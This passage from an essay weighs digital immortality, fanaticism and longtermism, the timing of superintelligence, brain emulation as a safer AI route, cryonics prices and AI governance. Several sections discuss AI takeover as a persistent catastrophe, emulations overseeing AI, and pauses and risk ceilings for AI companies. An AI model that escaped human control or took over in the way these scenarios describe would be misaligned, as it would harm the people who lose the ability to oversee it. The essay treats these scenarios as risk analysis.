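Two routes can also lead to the same outcome, as when claim 3 comes true through either a long life or a preserved brain. Suppose that, if the first two claims are true, a 40-year-old has a 30% chance of living to see the technique and, failing that, a 20% chance of a good enough preservation. With the other five claims at 80%, the first route alone gives digital immortality a 9.8% chance, and both routes together give it 14.4%. Preservation helps only with lasting until the technique exists. Both routes still depend on claim 5, that the upload is the same person, so lowering its probability from 80% to 47% would reduce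 the total to 8.5%.

### The argument from a vast prize

The case for letting such a chance dominate a plan has four premises:

1. A digital life could last for an enormous time, perhaps forever.
2. Each extra good year is worth as much as the last, without limit.
3. The chance of such a life is above zero, and people can raise it by what they do now.
4. People should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.

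Suppose that giving up the equivalent of one good year now would raise someone's chance of a 10,000-year digital life by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected gain is ten years, so the sacrifice is worth making. If the life would last a million years, an extra chance of one in 100,000 would be worth the same. If the life were long enough, even a tiny increase in the chance of getting it would outweigh any ordinary goal.

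If a planner knew that the yearly risk of losing an upload was 0.4%, the first premise would look weak, because an extra tenth of a percentage point in the chance of being uploaded would add only three months of expected life. But nobody knows the risk. If there is a 1% chance that it is really one in a million, the average digital life rises from 250 years to about 10,250, and 98% of that comes from the 1% possibility. The premise therefore holds only because of a scenario that the planner thinks very unlikely.

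Many people would reject the second premise, since the ten-thousandth year might matter less to them than the next one. If an endless life is worth no more than 1,000 good years, then a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth less than nine good hours.

The third premise leaves out bad outcomes. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a version of the argument that also covers disasters, in which a tiny chance of something terrible enough is worse than any ordinary misfortune. Someone who lets a remote chance of endless happiness outweigh everything else must do the same with a remote chance of an endless life as a captive. Whether to upload would then depend on which of the two tiny probabilities was larger, and nobody can estimate either.

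### Acting on tiny probabilities

Most philosophers who resist the argument attack the fourth premise. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) imagines a thief who has forgotten his gun. He claims to have magic powers and asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal how likely he is to keep whatever promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The thief then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

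The thief's trick is to choose the prize after hearing the odds. A company selling digital immortality could do the same by promising a longer life to anyone who seemed doubtful. Pascal had a good defence earlier in the conversation, when the thief offered only money, because he thought a large sum was less likely to arrive than a small one. A customer can likewise say that a million-year life is much less likely than a 100-year one. This defence works against most sales pitches, but it fails if the promised reward grows faster than the customer's doubt.

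In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, a view most people find absurd. He defines it as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some outcome is so good that having that probability of it is better than the certain benefit. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can buy malaria nets and certainly save one life, or fund research that will almost certainly fail but might allow infinitely many blissful digital lives in the distant future. *Summary*, Harris's short guide to the paper, describes the research charity as one that tries to simulate brains on computers. Under fanaticism, the donor should fund the research even if the odds of success are one in 10^100.

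Some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a threshold. Nicholas Smith argues that nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error, and treating a tiny probability as zero falls within that margin. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the threshold. If people may ignore anything below ε, they may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, until they may ignore everything. A planner could also manipulate a threshold. For example, one who ignores risks below 1% could dismiss a 10% risk by dividing it into twenty causes at 0.5% each.

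Bradley Monton has a better argument for individuals to refuse long shots. Choosing by expected value works well for someone who faces many gambles, because the results average out. But each person has only one life, which is too short to expect to win a one-in-a-trillion gamble. Wilkinson grants that this seems a good reason to refuse such gambles when only one's own life is at stake. He finds it less persuasive for moral choices, since many people make separate attempts to improve the world and a few of the long shots might succeed.

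Someone planning for their own survival can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance, but not a 1.6% chance. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and he calls this clearly foolish. If we could dismiss digital immortality because it is only 1.6% likely, most people shouldn't insure their houses either.

Wilkinson's simplest argument for fanaticism, which he takes from Nicholas Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better. Saving vastly more lives seems better still, even if the probability falls by another one part in a million. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, yet every trade seemed like an improvement. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must refuse one of the trades, and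 hold that no number of extra lives could make up for a drop of one part in a million. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easy to accept.

His later arguments try to show that refusing such trades has unwelcome implications. One way to justify refusing is to say that the value of the world levels off as good lives accumulate. But then the importance of saving a life today would depend on how many good lives there had already been, and a donor might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that nobody can keep the intuitions against fanaticism in every case. These are good reasons to distrust any simple rule about small chances, but they give a planner little reason to act on one-in-a-trillion chances, because the estimates themselves could easily be wrong by a factor of a million.

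### Effects on the far future

For a charity or a government, the vast prize is the number of people who might live in the future. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin in about a century. They use these rough estimates of how many lives are still to come:

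| Where civilisation lasts | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

Numbers this large matter only if someone can still influence them. Greaves and MacAskill look for "persistent states", conditions that the world would be unlikely to leave once in them. Extinction is the clearest case, and rule by a superintelligent AI might be another. In their comparison, $100 spent on malaria nets saves an average of 0.025 lives. For AI safety, they assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that spending $1 billion would reduce that chance by 1% of its value. With 10^24 expected future people, $100 spent on AI safety would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives.

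Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate leaves out digital minds and space travel. On that estimate, $100 spent on AI safety is still worth 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as $100 spent on bed nets, while spending on asteroids or pandemics does less good than bed nets. The longtermist case for preventing an AI takeover therefore holds without digital minds, provided the guesses about AI risk are roughly right. Greaves and MacAskill also aren't sure that their view would hold if society already spent a tenth of its income on such work.

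Longtermism gives much less support to digital immortality, because whether particular people alive today survive as uploads makes almost no difference to totals of this size. Uploading appears in the argument mainly as a danger, since a dictator might copy his mind into a machine to keep his ideology in power after his death.

Critics object that nobody knows what will help people in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the objection with longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. They reply that planners can include a category for possibilities they haven't thought of, and that work on AI safety is more likely to help than to backfire. The reply is fairly convincing for research on controlling AI, which has a definite purpose and addresses a danger that may arrive within decades. It would be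 much weaker for an attempt to write laws now for a society of uploads.

Planners who are unsure what would help can pay for research or save money for later. Savings can last a long time. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be paid out after 100 and 200 years, and by 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million. This also gives some reason to think a fund could pay for storing a preserved brain for a century.

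Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calculates how quickly influence over the future can fade before longtermism fails. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. If people never leave the Solar System, the second option is worth roughly

p × v ÷ r

where p is the amount by which the gift raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, v is the value of each later year of civilisation, and r is the yearly chance of an event that cancels the gift's effect. A later extinction would cancel it, and so would the arrival of another civilisation to replace ours.

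Tarsney deliberately sets p, the probability of making a difference, very low, at 2 × 10^−14, and v, the value of each year the difference lasts, at 6 billion years of healthy life. Each year is then worth 0.00012 years of healthy life in expectation, so the effect has to last about 83 million years on average to match public health. With p at 10^−10 and v a hundred times larger, 167 years would be enough. If people settle other stars, the value at stake grows with the volume of space they occupy, and longtermism beats public health even with the lower p, provided that events that would cancel the effect happen less than about once every 7,400 years.

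To allow for uncertainty, Tarsney then assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events come no more than once in a million years. The gift is then worth 47 times as much as public health. If he gives a one-in-a-million chance to a future in which settlers fill each star system with simulated minds, instead of assuming great stability, the gift is worth about 1,100 times as much as public health. Nearly all the value comes from very unlikely combinations of assumptions, so the conclusion is robust for people who accept fanaticism but doubtful for everyone else.

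Under the model, if other researchers would have built brain emulation ten years later, a funder's influence mostly ends after those ten years. Bringing emulation forward from 2070 to 2060 might matter enormously to people who would otherwise die in the 2060s, but it would probably change little about the year 3000. A funder should therefore judge the project by its benefits to people living around the 2060s. Preventing a takeover is different, because nobody could easily make up for a failure to prevent one.

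A longtermist does not have to reorganise everything around the far future. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view and leave a more expansive one open. Finding a few excellent ways to spend money on the future does not show that a whole society should give up its other aims.

### Choosing a policy that works in many futures

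Expected-value calculations need probabilities, and for most of these scenarios planners have only guesses. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes an alternative called robust decision-making, which aims to produce better decisions without first producing better predictions. It works roughly like this:

1. The planners list their goals, the policies they could adopt and the things they are unsure about.
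2. They test each policy in many possible futures, usually with a computer model.
3. They look for the conditions that make each policy fail.
4. They change the policy so that it fails less often. Usually they add a cheap early action, signposts to watch for, and a response to each signpost.

The planners then choose a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. In an early application, analysts compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 simulated futures. They measured each policy by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best policy for each future. A combination of taxes and subsidies performed well.

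Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend treating human-level AI as a contingency, like an attack on Taiwan. They also warn against preparing only for futures that seem comfortable.

Suppose a government is choosing how to spend a fixed budget over fifty years. It could carry on as now, or it could bet on uploading by moving money from pensions and hospitals into brain preservation and emulation. It could also hedge by keeping most ordinary spending, paying for strong oversight of AI and funding a little research on interfaces and emulation. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for how well its citizens would be living at the end of the fifty years. In the table, uploading means that all six claims come true for many of them.

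| Policy | Slow change | AI takeover | Merger | Uploading | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 80 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Bet on uploading | 30 | 5 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Hedge | 75 | 30 | 65 | 70 | 30 |

The hedge has the smallest worst-case regret. It scores 5 points less than carrying on if change is slow, and 20 points more if AI systems take over. The government can also work out how likely a scenario must be for another policy to be better. The bet beats the hedge only if uploading is more than about 56% likely, assuming the odds of the other three scenarios stay at 60 to 15 to 20. Carrying on beats the hedge if slow change is more than about 86% likely, whatever the chances of the other scenarios.

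Without the uploading column, the largest regrets are 20 for carrying on, 50 for the bet and 5 for the hedge. The government still chooses the hedge and changes only the small emulation budget, which it can spend on something else. The bet is now the worst policy in every remaining scenario.

A government that chose by expected value could reach a very different answer. Suppose the chances are 60% for slow change, 15% for takeover, 20% for merger and 5% for uploading. On the scores in the table, the hedge comes first with 66, carrying on gets 63.5 and the bet gets about 32. But if the government gives an endless life 10,000 points instead of 100, the bet's score rises to about 527. Removing uploading cuts the bet's score to 28 and the government switches to the hedge, so its whole plan had depended on the score it gave that one outcome.

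Keeping an option open can capture much of a large prize. If the hedge secures none of the endless life, the bet beats it once the prize is worth more than about 785 points. If a modest research programme would let the government catch up later and secure nine-tenths of the prize, that threshold rises to about 7,150 points. Someone who accepts fanaticism can always imagine a larger prize, but would first have to explain why the modest programme was not enough.

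The hedge needs signposts, each tied to a specific change in the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should stop assuming slow AI progress if systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. For merger, the signpost could be healthy people with implants making choices at more than 50 bits per second. For uploading, it could be an emulated mouse that remembers what the living mouse learned. If no such mouse exists by 2050, when even Schons's later date will have passed, the government should cut its emulation budget.

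The government can wait for some signposts before spending, but not for others. It can put off heavy spending on emulation until a mouse brain emulation works and still start then, though some people who might have been saved will die in the meantime. If it puts off funding oversight until an AI takeover is obvious, it may no longer be able to fund anything.

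## Decisions that could rest on these visions

We can test how much a plan depends on digital immortality by removing that assumption and seeing whether the plan changes. In the invented government budget, removing it reversed the choice. The same test can be applied to four real decisions: when to build superintelligence, whether to fund brain emulation as a safer route than AI, how individuals should spend and save, and what governments should prepare for.

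### When to build superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A superintelligent AI that did what people wanted might reverse ageing, so each year of delay could lead to deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching such an AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

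His simplest model offers two options, build now or never. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and L years if all goes well. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, building gives (1 − x) × L years on average. That beats 40 if

x < 1 − 40/L

Bostrom sets L, life expectancy, at 1,400 years. That is roughly how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. On those figures, people should accept any risk of death below 97% to gain that life expectancy.

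If people can also choose when to launch, the question is how long to wait for safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, they should launch once the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the chance after a success (1/L), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table applies both formulas. The last column assumes a 20% risk today that falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105.

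| Average years after a success (L) | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 15.7 years |
| 60 | 33% | 10.8 years |
| 200 | 80% | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 5 months |

The last row shows what uploads with backups might add. Bostrom leaves them out because his argument doesn't need them, and the table supports this, since removing them lengthens the wait by only three months. The cure for ageing matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, they should wait almost 11 years instead of 8 months. Doubt about the cure also lowers the risk worth accepting. If a safe superintelligence had a 10% chance of delivering 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the average would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk 77%. At a 1% chance, the highest acceptable risk would be 25%.

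The timing model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which implies over 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people are young, so most deaths come later. With the real death rate, the best wait for L = 1,400 is roughly eight to eleven years, depending on how fast deaths rise as today's population ages.

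Bostrom states that he counts only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom considers this reckless from someone whose earlier work did so much for the interests of future generations, and he fears that policymakers will take the results literally. On the most cautious of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, 10^14 people will live in the future. Anyone who counted those lives equally would accept a year's delay, with its 62 million deaths, in return for cutting the risk of extinction by less than one in a million.

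One online critic pointed out that in Bostrom's simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. This seems a decisive objection to using 97% as a guide. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about life expectancy, and Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

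Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Surgeons ask their patients for consent, and Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The best reply is that waiting also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, especially the old and the sick, who have the most to gain from an early launch. A vote would not remove that conflict, but it would show how many people want to take the risk of launching early.

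Valuing later years less than earlier ones also lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose someone would bet their life on doubling their remaining years only if the chance of winning were at least 90%. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes just over five doublings, and 0.9 raised to that power is 0.58, so this person should accept a risk of up to 42%, not 97%. Bostrom uses a figure from health economics that implies people would take the doubling at a 60% chance of winning, and so would accept a risk of up to 93%. Haggstrom suspects that most people, if asked, would refuse even 1%.

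Bostrom recommends reaching human-level AI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers will learn fastest once they can test the real system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a similar pause, in which a company puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then develops its models on the original schedule. Because its supply of chips grows during the pause, the company can catch up to its old pace with a smaller share of them and keep the rest on safety research. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

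Those figures rest on a forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. But the possible gain from delaying for that research is much larger than the possible loss. With L at 1,400, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% raises average remaining life from 350 years to about 1,260, even after allowing for a year's delay at Bostrom's exaggerated death rate. If the research achieved nothing, the delay would shorten average remaining life by about eight years. The more serious danger is a badly run pause. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military projects or letting a short pause become a permanent ban.

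Digital immortality, if anything, strengthens the case for waiting, because someone who died during the pause would not have lost everything if their preserved brain had a fair chance of revival. Critics made this argument to Bostrom in an online discussion. He replied that preservation may already work well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it.

### Emulation as a safer route than AI

Andregg argues that a few laboratories are building AI systems whose inner workings nobody can see, while everyone else hopes those systems will share human values. In this view, an upload would start with a person's values, memories and moral intuitions, so people could keep up with superintelligence by becoming software.

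Using emulations of trustworthy people to keep AI safe doesn't require digital immortality. An emulation could oversee AI just as well if it felt nothing or wasn't the same person as the original. It does have to be accurate, affordable and ready in time.

The 2026 calculation of an upload's maximum speed comes from a memo on this question, and its author is pessimistic about timing, cost and reliability. Human-level AI will probably come first, and a human emulation would then take at least another year. An hour of an emulated person's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000 in computing, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. A slightly inaccurate emulation of a wise adviser might behave as if drunk.

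Emulations could therefore matter mainly if governments halted AI development for long enough to build them. The memo's author estimates what $100 million spent now would add:

- It would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months.
- That would raise the chance of emulations arriving before the halt collapsed by about 0.3 percentage points.
- The chance that there is such a halt, and that emulations are useful during it, is about 1%.
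- In that case, having them in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying these four guesses gives a reduction of three in a million. The author concludes that the spending is probably not cost-effective compared with other work on existential risk, though a $10 million programme might be. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a reduction of three in a million would save about 25,000 lives in expectation, at $4,000 each, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's figure for malaria nets. But the author calls the 10 points generous, and halving any one of the four guesses would double the cost per life.

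Other critics think emulation research makes AI more dangerous. To emulate a whole brain, researchers would first have to work out how parts of it learn. AI companies could use those discoveries long before anyone had emulated a complete person, and a partial emulation might have much of the brain's ability without the features that make people care about one another. Using machine learning to fill gaps in biological knowledge would increase this risk, because it is easier to train a system to be capable than to be human in the right ways. Andregg himself lists discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" among the benefits of emulation.

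The memo's author doubts that the effect is large, estimating that $100 million for emulation would speed up AI by about a day. The harm also depends on the project. One neuroscience-minded commentator wants more maps of the brain regions behind innate drives such as compassion, which might help engineers build kinder AI, and thinks these maps would reveal little about how the cortex learns. The best compromise seems to be that a funder worried about AI could pay for such maps and leave the brain's learning rules to medical funders, who should weigh the danger too. This reasoning holds even if nobody ever survives as an upload.

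### Paying for preservation and saving for retirement

Brain preservation is the only one of the four decisions that makes little sense without digital immortality. Some customers hope to be revived biologically instead, but if neither is possible, their money buys little except research and comfort.

Preservation prices vary more than tenfold. The Cryonics Institute charges lifetime members $28,000 and annual members $35,000, usually paid through life insurance, according to SevenPonds' *Alternatives To Burial*. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* gives $220,000 as the minimum for preserving a whole body at Alcor, another provider. In *Nectome*, Harms reports an early price of $20,000, available until the end of April and described as a 92% discount, which implies a full price of $250,000. He bought two preservations, though he warns of severe uncertainty about whether Nectome will succeed as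 a business.

Suppose a customer expects 100 good years from a successful revival and values each at $50,000, so that success is worth $5 million.

| Option | Price | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Nectome, early price | $20,000 | 0.4% |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 to $35,000 | 0.6% to 0.7% |
| Alcor, whole body | $220,000 | 4.4% |
| Nectome, implied full price | $250,000 | 5% |

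The surveys of practitioners and neuroscientists allow a rough estimate of the real chance. The factors are 64% for dying close enough to the provider, 67% for surviving storage, 74% for someone developing a revival method, 41% for the memories still being there, 50% for consciousness, 47% for being the same person, and 80% for acceptable terms. Multiplying them gives about 2.4%, which would justify the cheap options but not the expensive ones. The survey answers are not independent, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be much lower, because the 41% applied to Song's method under good conditions, which most customers won't get. For someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, none of these prices would be justified.

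Companies selling preservation sound far more confident than the neuroscientists surveyed. In *Less Dead*, Nectome's founder calls its service a "non-Pascal's wager version of cryonics" and states that it keeps enough detail for long-term memories to count as preserved under "current neuroscience". If preservation fails, the customer's heirs bear most of the loss, which is a fair reason for the customer to tell them before signing up.

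Giving up a pension is a far bigger gamble. On a podcast in January 2026, Musk told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because AI and robots would give everyone whatever they wanted. In *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had three months' expenses saved. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Musk was still predicting the end of money shortly before SpaceX's flotation in June, which made him the world's first trillionaire.

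Someone with $4,500 a month after tax could save $500 of it for 20 years. At 4% a year above inflation, the savings would grow to about $183,000, enough to pay $968 a month for a 25-year retirement on top of a state pension of $2,000 a month. If each doubling of income is worth the same to this person, not saving makes sense only if they are more than about 76% sure that Musk's abundance will arrive in time and reach them. The threshold is high because a non-saver would have a third less to live on for the rest of their life if Musk is wrong, while a saver would have given up only some holidays and restaurant meals if he is right.

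Musk could also be right about the robots but wrong about who benefits. If AI pushes wages down and company profits up, people who own shares will do much better than people who own nothing. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, calls herself an AI optimist and invests accordingly, through an index fund. So the technology could arrive on Musk's schedule and make savings more important. Digital immortality is also a reason to save, because an upload would have to pay its host. Anyone who expects to live as software should therefore be saving more than other people.

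### What governments and laboratories plan for

Loss of control over AI has already entered official planning. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to assess loss of control as one of four major risks. Other proposals go further. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". Gan describes four ways to slow a leading AI company that a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, has set out:

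- a temporary pause on more capable models
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a nine-month lag on the models a company uses for its own AI research
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

A limit of 1% risk a month allows a large total risk. A company that stayed exactly at the limit would run a 17% risk over 18 months, which is how long the group expects the most dangerous stretch of development to last at full speed. Three such companies would run a combined risk of 42% if their risks were independent. A limit on total risk would protect people better than a monthly limit.

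Rules on neurotechnology deal mainly with living people. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and UNESCO adopted a global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025. Implants already record such data, so these rules are useful whether or not anyone merges with a machine. A scan of a dead customer's brain would hold far more private information than any implant records, and protecting it would take only a short addition to existing law.

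AI laboratories have gone in nearly the opposite direction from the state legislators who have denied personhood to software. Anthropic began research in 2025 on whether its models might have welfare that matters, and let some of them end abusive conversations.

Published scenarios mostly leave uploading out. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science set out five futures for AI in 2030, ranging from disappointing progress to systems close to human-level AI, and none included uploaded people. RAND's recommendations to planners also concern human-level AI. It is reasonable to leave uploads out of plans for the next decade, since even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s.

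Brain preservation is different because companies already sell it. Once preserved, a customer can't check the result, complain or switch providers, and the company has to stay solvent for perhaps a century. Even if regulators believe nobody will ever be revived, they could require providers to hold money for storage in a separate trust, have independent laboratories examine samples from each brain, and arrange in advance for another organisation to take over the brains if the company fails.
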